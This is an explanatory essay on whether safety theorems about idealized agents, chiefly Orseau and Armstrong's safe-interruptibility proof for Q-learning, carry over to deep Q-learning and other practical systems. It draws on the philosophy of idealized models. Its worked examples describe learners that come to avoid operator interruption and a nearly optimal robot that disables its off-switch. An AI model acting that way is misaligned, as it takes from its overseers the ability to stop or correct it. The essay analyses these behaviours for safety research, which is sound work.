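# When safety results proved for idealized agents hold for practical AI systems

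## The question and the basic concepts

AI safety researchers have proved a fair number of theorems about how artificial agents behave. For example, they have proved that one kind of learner will not learn to resist interruption, and that another would seize control of its own reward. Most of these theorems concern idealized agents, such as ones that keep a complete table of values, optimize exactly, or have unlimited computing power. Companies build neural networks, which engineers train with methods they adopted because they work, and mathematicians can prove little about these networks. So it is often unclear whether a theorem about an idealized agent supports any claim about a neural network.

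Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, does not in the long run learn to stop a human operator from interrupting it. Their proof covers the textbook version, which stores its estimates in a table. On larger problems, engineers use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and adds heuristics to keep training stable. Deep Q-learning takes its central formula from Q-learning, but the proof does not cover it. Suppose an engineer has trained a robot with deep Q-learning and wants to know whether it will come to resist its off switch. Can she learn anything from the theorem?

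### How a Q-learner learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state.

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and fetch boxes, for a reward of 1 each. Going outside earns nothing in itself. To complete the example, we can suppose that a robot outside can either fetch another box or go back in for no reward. The task then has two states with two actions in each, and it is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

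A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. To compare policies, we calculate the value of each, which is the expected total of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. Sorting boxes forever has a value of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Going outside and fetching boxes forever has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot should go outside.

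Q-learning learns this without knowing the rules of the warehouse. It keeps a Q-table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the value of taking that action in that state and then acting as well as possible. Here is the robot's table early in training, with invented estimates, beside the correct values.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Estimate so far | Correct value |
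|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Sort | 0.6 | Inside | 4 | 8.7 |
| Inside | Go out | 0 | Outside | 2 | 9 |
| Outside | Fetch a box | 1 | Outside | 5 | 10 |
| Outside | Go in | 0 | Inside | 3 | 8.1 |

After each step the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the previous state, a is the action taken there, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot goes out. The reward is 0 and the best estimate outside is 5, so the bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The old entry was 2, so the new one is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25, which is closer to 9. With many repetitions, the whole table approaches the correct values. The robot must also keep trying actions that look bad, since its estimates may be wrong. The usual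 method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

The maximum in the formula matters a great deal for interruption. Sarsa, a close cousin of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent takes next. If the robot steps outside and goes straight back in, Sarsa computes 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and moves the entry to 2.35, whereas Q-learning would move it to 3.25. Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows. Q-learning is off-policy, which the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines as learning the value of one policy while following another.

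The arithmetic is the same whether the robot went back in because it was exploring or because an operator overrode it on account of rain. Suppose operators override it on half of its steps outside. For a robot that starts inside, a policy of always heading out is then worth only about 3.1, compared with 6 for sorting. A learner that counts the interruptions will therefore settle on staying in, having learned to avoid its operators. Q-learning leaves the forced action out of the calculation, and Orseau and Armstrong built their proof on this feature.

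### What holds in the limit

The claim that the table approaches the correct values is an asymptotic result, a theorem about what holds in the limit of unlimited time or data. The estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if several conditions hold. The number of states must be finite, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the rewards must stay within fixed bounds. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, the learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite, as with rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The fixed rate of 0.5 in the example above does not meet this last condition.

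Such a theorem implies that errors eventually vanish, but not how accurate the table will be after a thousand steps, or even a billion. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility has the same limitation. It allows interruptions to bias the agent's decisions during learning, as long as the bias fades away over time. A robot could in principle satisfy the definition and still avoid being interrupted by its operators for its entire working life.

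How long "eventually" takes can depend on details that seem minor. Orseau and Armstrong's proof allows the robot to act at random with probability 1/log *t* at step *t*, which falls to one in a hundred only after about 10⁴³ steps. The proof also allows a probability of one over the square root of the number of visits to a state, which falls to one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. Both schedules give the same guarantee in the limit, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to an engineer.

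### Safety properties, dangers and guarantees

A safety property is a stated condition on an agent's behaviour, such as not learning to prevent its own interruption. Transfer here means inferring a claim about a practical system from a theorem about an idealized agent. The theorem alone cannot justify this inference, because some of its assumptions are false of the practical system. Transfer needs a further premise, supported separately, that the differences between the agent and the system do not matter for the property. Philosophers of science have met the same problem in physics and biology, where models contain many idealizations (deliberate falsehoods, such as frictionless planes). One of their remedies is robustness analysis, which means deriving the same result from models that make different assumptions.

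It also matters whether a theorem is a danger result, which shows that an idealized agent would misbehave, or a guarantee, which shows that it would not. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, works on the theory of idealized agents. In his post *Modeling versus Implementation*, he is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict that a plan for making AI safe will fail. But he thinks that concluding a plan will work requires knowing that the model stays accurate through vast increases in intelligence.

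The asymmetry is justified only when danger results serve as counterexamples. Plans for safe AI usually rest on a general argument, and a single clear case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails refutes it, even if nobody could build the agent in question. A safety guarantee, however, must hold despite every difference between the idealized agent and the real system. Someone who uses a danger result to predict that a particular neural network will misbehave, because the idealized agent would, needs the same extra premise as someone offering a guarantee.

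### From modeling to implementation

Wyeth wrote the post to distinguish two attitudes among theorists. Some hope that programmers will turn their theory into code and run it. Wyeth mostly wants a model of very intelligent agents from which to draw conclusions about safety. A commenter replied that the attitudes form more of a spectrum than a dichotomy, and described four points along it.

At the implementation end, the theorem is about the exact algorithm that runs, and formal verification can extend the proof to the code. Slightly further along, the theorem is about an algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical, perhaps because other designs outperform it. The code that runs is closely related to that algorithm, and its builders have good arguments that the differences preserve the safety property. Further still, the real algorithm resembles the idealized one about as much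 as deep Q-learning resembles plain Q-learning. The idealized algorithm inspired the real one, which relies heavily on heuristics, and there is some reason to hope that these preserve the property. At the modeling end, the theorem is about something like AIXI, an agent that maximizes expected reward across all computable environments and that no computer could run. Researchers can then only hope that real systems will have similar properties.

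Deep Q-learning is still off-policy, which is encouraging because the interruption proof depends on that feature. However, a common addition to the method affects this feature, though it looks like a detail of training efficiency. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a network because the table becomes infinite as soon as states or actions vary continuously, according to O'Reilly's *Deep Q-Networks*, a textbook chapter. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the estimates for the next state. According to the documentation of DI-engine, a software library for reinforcement learning, deep Q-learning has changed dramatically since its publication in *Nature*, and one addition now in wide use is an update that sums the rewards of several steps instead of one. As Sutton and Barto explain, such a sum depends on actions that the agent actually took, so an off-policy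 learner has to reweight it or otherwise correct for them. If an engineer leaves the correction out, forced actions influence the estimates again.

The commenter went on to say that one line is too few, and named three things that can vary separately:

- how strong the arguments are for the analogy between the formal object and the running code, from "they are literally the same" down to intuition;
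- how much evidence there is for the formal statement, from a proof down to a failure to disprove it after trying hard;
- how well justified, or how testable, the assumptions are, and in particular whether they assume away the core of the problem.

The formal statement of the interruption theorem has a proof, but the analogy with deep Q-learning is partial, as noted above. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which means that the robot can never break itself, or anything else, beyond repair. That is a lot to assume in a theorem about safety, and Orseau and Armstrong themselves call the assumptions strong.

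For safety, the commenter wanted to stay as close to the implementation end as possible, and suggested ways to do so while still using heuristics. One is to state what the heuristic must do for the theorem to hold, and then test whether it does. Another is to limit the damage the heuristic can do. The system might require a formal certificate with each of the heuristic's suggestions, or the designers might prove that, whatever the heuristic suggests, the whole system never does worse than a simple reference policy such as doing nothing. A more speculative idea was to prove safety for heuristics that behave like random ones, which would give at least some evidence that the overall design is robust. Another participant thought it unrealistic to expect anything better than the resemblance between deep Q-learning and plain Q-learning, or than a model like AIXI.

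Some sceptics complain that research on idealized agents has persistently failed to produce testable predictions about current or near-future AI. They take that record as a sign that the idealized models are irrelevant to real systems.

People who work on such models concede part of this. In the discussion of his post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth wrote that statements about AIXI will at best hold asymptotically for real systems. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that hold regardless of constant factors, and he suspects that such factors would ruin an attempt to give an AI exactly the right values. In July 2026 he and others nevertheless announced AIXI Labs, a safety organization that plans to apply methods developed for idealized agents to agents based on large language models, and to test them there. Its founders believe that agents that keep learning over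 long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they say the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on the announcement asked them to distinguish two claims. The commenter found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that AI systems will converge to it as developers use today's popular methods to train them to be more capable over longer tasks.

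## How philosophers of science justify conclusions from idealized models

Physicists and biologists routinely reason from false models, often with good results. A textbook calculation of how fast a ball rolls down a slope ignores air resistance, but the answer is accurate enough for most purposes. Philosophers of science have spent decades asking when such reasoning is justified. They have found no general justification for trusting idealized models, but they have described several ways to check a particular model, and these checks also work for theorems about idealized agents.

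### Putting the complications back

One way to check a conclusion from an idealized model is to put the omitted complications back and see whether the conclusion still holds. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described this in 1985 as part of what he called Galilean idealization. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall in a vacuum. He had no vacuum, so he studied cases with as little resistance as he could manage and assumed that a body in a vacuum would behave in roughly the same way. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, read McMullin as requiring that scientists could, at least in principle, later use theory to guide the removal of a model's false assumptions, a process called de-idealization.

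One of McMullin's examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which Luo and Chua (2026) discuss at length in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed in place, as if it had infinite mass, and ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. His model still gave nearly the right value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. This success did not depend on either false assumption. Letting the nucleus move changes the predicted energies by only about one part in 1,800. When Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity in 1916, the revised model accounted for a fine splitting of the spectral lines and still gave Bohr's results for slow electrons.

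De-idealization can also show where a result stops holding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, with R a constant. It assumes that gas molecules take up no room and do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation drops both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* measures the attraction between molecules and *b* the room they take up. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For one mole of nitrogen at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the two equations give pressures about 0.1 percent apart. At 0.2 litres, they differ by about 6 percent. A chemist can therefore use the ideal gas law at low pressure but should hesitate to use it at high pressure.

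McMullin also distinguished "construct" idealization, which simplifies the model, as Bohr did, from "causal" idealization, which simplifies the physical situation, as experimenters do in a laboratory (quoted in Bakshi, 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). Researchers who test a real neural network in a toy environment are using causal idealization. They have removed some false assumptions about the agent, but not those about the world it will work in.

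### Idealizations that nobody plans to remove

Scientists intend only some idealizations to be temporary. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three kinds by what scientists hope to achieve with them. In his account of Galilean idealization, scientists distort a model so that they can calculate with it, and plan to remove the distortion as their methods improve. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. Boyle's law, for example, ignores collisions between gas molecules, but including them would not change the predictions for a thin gas. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models, such as the three that the US National Weather Service uses for forecasting, because no single model serves all their purposes.

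When a safety theorem assumes that an agent has unlimited computation, a theorist can regard the assumption as a Galilean idealization, in which case someone still has to work out what happens when computation is limited. If she regards it as minimalist instead, she is claiming that the limits do not affect whether the safety property holds, and the theorem does not support that claim.

Rohwer and Rice think Weisberg's list is incomplete. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price used in 1973 to study why animals often hold back in fights. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and doves retreat if the opponent fights. The prize adds V to an animal's reproductive success, and an injury subtracts C. Two hawks average (V − C)/2 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove nothing, and two doves average V/2 each. Suppose V is 2, C is 10 and a fifth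 of the animals are hawks. A hawk then averages 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and a dove averages 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Neither does better, so the mixture is stable and most of the animals avoid fighting.

The game assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and other things that are false of real animals. Rohwer and Rice argue that removing these assumptions would not help, because Maynard Smith and Price only wanted to show that selection among individuals could produce restraint, which many biologists had thought required selection for the good of the group. Similarly, a result showing danger doesn't need its idealizations removed when it serves as a counterexample to a general argument for safety, but removing them is crucial for a safety guarantee.

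### How realistic is realistic enough?

McMullin's critics think de-idealization is too demanding. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists seldom start from the real world in all its detail and then simplify, so they have no series of steps to reverse. Weisberg thinks the final goal of Galilean idealization is a complete representation, which no science has.

Luo and Chua accept this criticism of complete de-idealization and relax the standard in two ways. The comparison model only has to be more realistic than the idealized one in relevant respects, so it may still contain falsehoods. And the two models only have to be close enough for the purpose. For example, a stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

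Luo and Chua then describe three procedures that meet the relaxed standard. The first is to de-idealize within one family of models, as with the gas laws, where changing a few numbers turns the idealized model into more realistic ones. Where no such numbers exist, the second is to compare different families. Early models of black holes, for instance, were perfectly symmetric and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry caused the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur without it, though they defined a singularity differently, as a path through spacetime that ends after a finite length. Luo and Chua think the two concepts are similar enough for the proof to support the older models. The third procedure is to compare predictions with measurements as scientists refine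 the model, and to study the size and pattern of the remaining errors.

An engineer with a deep Q-learning robot will find the first procedure hard, since she can't turn a table into a neural network by varying a single number. She can still compare related algorithms and measure what the robot does. But she should be careful about how similar two concepts have to be. "Never avoids its operators" and "stops avoiding its operators in the limit" are similar concepts, but the difference matters to the operators, because a robot that meets only the second description could avoid them for a long time before it stops.

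### Approximate descriptions and invented systems

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations, which are inexact descriptions of a real system, from idealizations, which are invented systems. This distinction is useful for theorems about limits. For example, a body that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium has speed (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) after time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. Early in the fall, this is very nearly gt. As an inexact description of the real body's speed, gt is an approximation. It is also the exact speed of an imaginary body that falls in a vacuum, and Norton calls that body an idealization. Most authors instead use the word for the false assumption that defines the imaginary body, which here is that there is no resistance.

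We can always go from the invented system to an approximate description by keeping the formula and dropping the system. The reverse step can fail, as Norton shows with a geometric example. Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces longer and longer ellipsoids, which in the limit become an infinite cylinder of radius 1. The cylinder's ratio of surface area to volume is 2, but the ratio for the ellipsoids approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36.

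The gap arises because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, however long it is. Its average radius is π/4, and the average of its squared radius is 2/3. For a long thin shape, the ratio of area to volume is close to twice the average radius divided by the average squared radius, which is 3π/4 here. If we instead lengthen the sphere by inserting a cylinder between two round caps, the caps affect the ratio less and less as the cylinder grows, and the ratio approaches 2. Both sequences of shapes have the same limit, but the ratio approaches the limit's own ratio only in the sequence with the inserted cylinder.

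A theorem about an agent with unlimited computation, such as AIXI, describes a system at an ideal limit. An engineer needs to know what happens to the proven property as real agents approach that limit, and this may depend on how they approach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a condition for drawing conclusions from ideal limits: the closer a system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. Physicists know of cases that violate this condition, and Luo and Chua mention one. As the cosmological constant shrinks to zero, a curved spacetime flattens, but its energy does not change smoothly into that of flat spacetime.

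### The Volterra principle

When nobody has a more realistic model that they trust, scientists can still vary the false assumptions and see whether the result changes. This is called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins used the slogan "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" when he recommended it in 1966.

The standard example concerns fish. During the First World War, people fished less in the Adriatic, and the fishery statistics showed a shift towards predators. After the war, fishing resumed and the proportions shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had also proposed. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, gives them as follows, with x for the number of prey, y for the number of predators, and x′ and y′ for their rates of change:

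x′ = rx − axy

y′ = bxy − my

The prey grow at rate r without predators, and the predators die off at rate m without prey. The terms with xy represent predators eating prey, which reduces the prey at rate a and increases the predators at rate b. Both populations stay constant when the right-hand sides are zero, which happens at x = m/b and y = r/a. So the equilibrium number of prey depends on the predators' death rate, and the equilibrium number of predators depends on the prey's growth rate.

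Away from equilibrium the populations cycle endlessly, but their averages over each cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by x gives the prey's growth rate per head, r − ay. The prey return to their starting number after a full cycle, so this rate averages zero, and the average of y must be r/a. By the same argument, the average of x is m/b.

Suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both pests and their predators. This lowers r and raises m. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, where a is 0.1 and b is 0.01.

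| | Before spraying | With spraying |
|---|---|---|
| Prey growth rate, r | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Predator death rate, m | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average prey, m/b | 50 | 70 |
| Average predators, r/a | 10 | 8 |
| Prey per predator | 5 | 8.75 |

The farmer ends up with more pests. Because predators now die faster, they need more prey to keep up their numbers. The prey grow more slowly, so they can sustain fewer predators. Fishing acts like the pesticide, which is why the prey did better in peacetime. The Volterra principle is the general claim that removing a constant proportion of both species raises the number of prey relative to predators.

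The equations make crude assumptions, such as that the prey never run out of food and the predators never get full. Räz reports that many mathematical biologists do not consider the model realistic, partly because small additions to the equations change the overall pattern of behaviour. So the principle might be an artefact of the model.

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, checked this by varying three things. They first varied the parameters and found that the principle holds for any positive values of a, b, r and m, as long as the pesticide does not wipe out the prey's growth. They also varied the structure of the model by assuming that the environment can support at most K prey, which changes the growth term to rx(1 − x/K). The equilibrium number of prey is still m/b, but the number of predators is now (r/a)(1 − x/K). With K at 200 and the other numbers as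 before, spraying raises the prey from 50 to 70 and lowers the predators from 7.5 to 5.2. The endless cycles, which were an artefact of unlimited growth, disappear and the populations settle down, but the pesticide still has the same effect.

Finally, they varied the mathematical representation by replacing the equations with computer simulations of individual animals, which move through a discrete space in discrete time and whose fates depend partly on chance. The principle still held. Weisberg and Reisman attributed it to a feature all their models share, which they call negative coupling and in which more predators mean fewer prey, and more prey mean more predators.

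Räz found that this diagnosis is not quite right. He proved the principle for a whole class of equations in which the prey's growth rate per head never rises with the number of prey, while each predator's catch always rises with it. The proof depends on both conditions. If the prey's growth rate per head rises with their numbers, as may happen in small populations, the principle can fail even though the species are negatively coupled. He also noticed a gap in Weisberg's earlier treatment of predators that get full. In that model the populations may cycle forever without settling, so a proof about the equilibrium supports predictions about the animals only if the populations' averages equal the equilibrium, which nobody had shown.

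### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that this agreement among models gives us no reason to believe the Volterra principle about real fish. If every model in the collection is false, their agreement does not show that the result is true of the world, unless we know that at least one of them represents the world faithfully. Levins replied that he had never meant robustness analysis to replace observation, only to help find the scope and limits of a result. Weisberg looked for a middle position, suggesting that robustness analysis gives "low-level confirmation", that is, confirmation that a kind of mathematics can adequately represent the phenomenon.

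Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, in *Buyer Beware* (2011), considered even this too generous. The models in a robustness analysis usually share some idealizations that nobody has varied, and the result may depend on those. They concluded that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses about causes, which scientists must then confirm by other means. Räz's proof strengthens their case by showing that Weisberg's different equations are special cases of one general model, and so less independent than they looked. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, likewise warn that the method may have little or no value for evaluating models. The worry has practical importance in climate science, where Wendy Parker examined in 2011 whether agreement among models makes a prediction likely to be true. The abstract on PhilArchive calls her findings "disappointing".

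Gareth Fuller and Armin Schulz replied in *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) that agreement among models can confirm a conclusion when their varied assumptions cover all the possibilities. Suppose we don't know whether crowding slows the growth of the prey. If the Volterra principle follows both when crowding has no effect and for every way crowding could slow growth, our ignorance doesn't matter, because one of those assumptions must be true as long as crowding doesn't speed growth up. Räz's theorem covers the possibilities in roughly this way, while Weisberg and Reisman's examples only sample them.

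This seems right, but it sets a high bar for AI safety. Orseau and Armstrong's comparison of several learning algorithms is a small robustness analysis, and it helps show which feature of Q-learning their proof depends on. But those few algorithms cover very little of the range of ways companies might train a neural network. Even when a result is robust, researchers still need evidence about the target. For example, the statistician Egon Pearson disputed the fishery figures as early as 1927, and more models could not settle that dispute.

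### Models that do not come apart

Much of this reasoning assumes that a model can be divided into a part that produces the result and a part that is harmless. In the Volterra case, the coupling between the species produces the result, and the assumption of unlimited food is harmless. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that philosophers rely on three assumptions here: that the relevant features of the real system are separable from the irrelevant ones, that the accurate parts of the model are separable from the inaccurate ones, and that the inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant. In his view, many of the best scientific models meet none of these conditions. The idealizations in these models interact and together distort nearly everything, including the features that matter most. Scientists accept the distortion because it lets them apply mathematics they could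 not otherwise use.

Rice suggests that such a model can still be informative because it belongs to the same universality class as its target, even if the two behave alike for different reasons. In physics, a universality class is a group of systems that show the same large-scale patterns despite great differences in their details. Other philosophers doubt that belonging to the same class can explain anything unless the model and the target have some features in common.

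Philosophers also disagree about how often idealizations are inseparable. A common example is the assumption that there are infinitely many particles, which is used in the theory of boiling and other phase transitions. Luo and Chua agree with those who think a large finite number is enough.

Even so, Rice's worry applies to Q-learning. An engineer can't replace the table with a neural network, keep the same schedule for trying actions, and assume the theorem still holds. With a network, an update made in one state also changes the estimates for other states, so visiting every state infinitely often no longer guarantees what it did with a table. Because changing one assumption can alter what the others guarantee, we have to check them together.

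### Coming closer to an ideal

Philosophers of rationality face a similar problem. On a common view, an ideally rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, but no real person's do. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel asks why real people should try to get closer to the ideal if the benefits might come only from reaching it. She argues that the benefits grow as people get closer, provided they approach the ideal in the right way.

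Suppose Ann is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 percent confident that it won't. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she is sure to lose 20 cents. If she lowers each confidence to 55 percent, the sure loss falls to 10 cents, and her beliefs become more accurate whether or not it rains. Her inaccuracy, measured by squaring the distance of each confidence from the truth and adding the results, falls from 0.52 to 0.505.

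She could also move to 90 percent for rain and 20 percent for no rain. Her sure loss would again be 10 cents, so by that measure she would be just as close to the ideal. But if it stays dry, her inaccuracy rises to 1.45. Both changes bring her closer to one benefit of being rational, avoiding a sure loss, but only the first also brings her closer to the other, accuracy.

An ideal market has to meet several conditions. In their 1956 paper "The General Theory of Second Best," the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition fails and nobody can fix it, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy.

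In a hypothetical market, a polluting factory can sell q units at a price of 10 − q. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. A monopolist maximizes profit by selling 4 units, while competing firms would sell 8, since they cut the price until it equals their production cost. The total benefit to society, after subtracting production costs and damage, is 4q − q²/2, which is 8 under monopoly and 0 under competition. Breaking up the monopoly removes one departure from the ideal market but makes society worse off, because the monopoly had been limiting pollution.

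We cannot measure how safe an agent is by counting how many of a theorem's assumptions it meets. Suppose an engineer changes a robot so that it meets four of the five assumptions instead of three. The theorem covers neither version, and it gives her no reason to expect the new one to be safer.

### A nearly optimal robot that disables its off-switch

The warehouse robot can show how a safety property might hold for an ideal agent but fail for one that is almost ideal. Once the robot is outside, fetching boxes forever at 1 each is worth 10.00, with the discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the robot also has an off-switch, which it can disable. The operators happen never to press the switch, so disabling it brings no benefit. Disabling it takes a moment, so the robot earns only 0.99 on that step.

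The best policy is to fetch boxes and leave the switch alone, so a theorist could correctly prove that an optimal robot never disables its off-switch. But a policy that disables the switch first and then fetches boxes is worth 0.99 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.99. That is 99.9 percent of the best possible value, so a nearly optimal robot is not necessarily close to safe.

Very small learning errors are enough to make one robot behave like the other. If the robot underestimates the value of leaving the switch alone by 0.006 and overestimates the value of disabling it by the same amount, its estimates are 9.994 and 9.996, so it disables the switch. An engineer who judged the robot by the rewards it collects would hardly notice the difference.

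Making the switch harder to disable helps less than one might expect. Suppose disabling it takes one step, during which the robot earns no reward. A robot that disables the switch immediately gets only 9.00. But later rewards count for less, so a robot that fetches 44 boxes first loses just 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.01. Its policy is again worth 9.99 at the start, even though it is certain to disable the switch.

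A stronger theorem would solve the problem by proving that every policy that ever disables the switch is worth at least 1 less than the best policy. Any robot that comes within less than 1 of the best value would then leave the switch alone. Another option is to measure closeness by the robot's actions instead of the value it achieves. If, at every step, its probability of taking each action is within one percentage point of that of the optimal robot, which never disables the switch, then its chance of disabling the switch on any one step is at most 1 percent, but over 100 steps the chance could still reach 63 percent.

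The same gap affects predictions of danger. If disabling the switch earned 1.01 instead of 0.99, the optimal robot would disable it, but a nearly optimal one might not. So a proof that perfect optimizers would be dangerous can be correct and still poorly predict what a trained network will do.

### Four questions

Four questions are worth asking before using a theorem about an idealized agent to draw a reassuring or alarming conclusion about a practical system.

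1. Which assumptions does the proof use that the practical system breaks? A paper may contain false assumptions that its proof never needs, and these do no harm. The assumptions that matter are the ones without which the proof fails.

2. Does the result survive when they are varied? A theorist can replace them with more realistic ones, or try several alternatives. Any assumption that all the versions share remains untested, and so do combinations that nobody has tried.

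3. Does the property hold near the ideal or only at it? An answer has to specify what "near" means, such as a small loss of reward or a small difference in the probabilities of actions. It also helps to know how quickly the property weakens with distance.

4. What independent evidence comes from the practical system? This means experiments or observations that could have gone against the theorem's prediction, on the system itself or on one very like it. High reward is not enough, since the robot that disables its off-switch earns almost as much as the one that leaves it alone.

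## Interrupting a Q-learner that stores its values in a table

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem is a good first case because it is about tabular Q-learning, an algorithm that people can run unmodified on any laptop. The proof still makes idealized assumptions, mostly about how long the robot learns and what its operators do.

### What counts as an interruption

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption, such as an operator carrying a robot in from the rain, as a temporary change in the robot's own policy. The robot follows its usual policy π until someone presses the button, and then follows an interruption policy, such as going in or standing still. We could also describe the interruption as a fact about the warehouse, but this gives the robot its reason to stay in.

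In state s, an interruptible robot therefore takes action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, and I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption. θ is built into the robot and is the probability that it obeys once someone has pressed the button. The proof requires θ to start below 1 and rise towards 1 over time, so the robot must sometimes ignore its button.

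A safely interruptible learner ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again. The definition considers a learner that operators have been interrupting up to time t, when they stop for good. It compares the value the learner would get by following its usual policy from then on with the best value any policy could get from the same situation. The learner is safely interruptible if, however the operators choose to interrupt it, some schedule of θ rising to 1 makes the difference between these values shrink to zero as t grows. A weaker version only requires the average difference to shrink to zero.

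Orseau and Armstrong ask only whether interruptions will spoil what the robot learns, and assume that its designers gave it the right reward function for its task. In the forum post *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) called interruptibility "safe policy change" and kept the word corrigibility for safe changes to an agent's values. The theorem also matters only while the robot is still learning. Once training is over, an engineer can add a button to the finished policy, and pressing it won't teach the robot anything.

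### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use a very small task to show why an agent might avoid interruption. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, *a* also earns 1 and *b* earns nothing. Operators interrupt the agent only in state 2, where they force it to take *b*.

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, the same policy starting from state 1 earns 1 on the first step and at most 0.5 on average on the second, which discounting reduces to 0.25. The remaining steps add at most 0.5, even if nobody interrupts the agent again. The policy is therefore worth at most 1.75, less than the 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 from staying in state 1 and taking *b* forever.

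An agent that maximizes the reward it will actually get therefore stays in state 1, giving up a tenth of a point on every step to avoid interruption. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best policy without interruptions. This difference never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weaker version of the definition.

### Why Q-learning has the property

The proof for Q-learning has three steps. The first is to show that the robot still tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is harder when operators keep overriding it. Orseau and Armstrong let the robot explore with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and ignore the button with the same probability. In the worst case, operators press the button on every visit, and neither the interruption policy nor the robot's current favourite is the action in question. The robot then tries that action only when it ignores the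 button and also happens to explore. With two actions to choose from, the chance is

1/√n × 1/√n × 1/2 = 1/(2n)

The sum of 1/(2n) over all visits is infinite, so with probability one the robot tries the action infinitely often. But the sum grows so slowly that the robot would try the action about seven times in its first million visits to the state.

This calculation also explains why θ must not rise too fast. If the chance of ignoring the button fell as 1/n instead, the robot would try the action only about 1.3 times on average, even if it ran forever, and its estimate might never become accurate. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether some other method would let θ rise faster. With the square-root schedule, the robot ignores one press in a thousand by its millionth visit to a state. With the logarithmic schedule, it still ignores about 7 percent of presses at its millionth step. An engineer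 can multiply both figures by a small constant, but the robot then explores more slowly.

The second step is to show that the table approaches the same values as it would without interruptions. The robot learns as much from a forced action as from a free one, because going in has the same consequences whoever chose it. The maximum in the update formula also doesn't depend on what the robot does next. Interruptions therefore change how often the robot updates each entry, but not the value that the entry approaches.

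The table's entries are now correct, and as exploration fades, the robot's usual policy picks the action with the highest entry. The robot would therefore act optimally if the interruptions stopped, as the definition requires.

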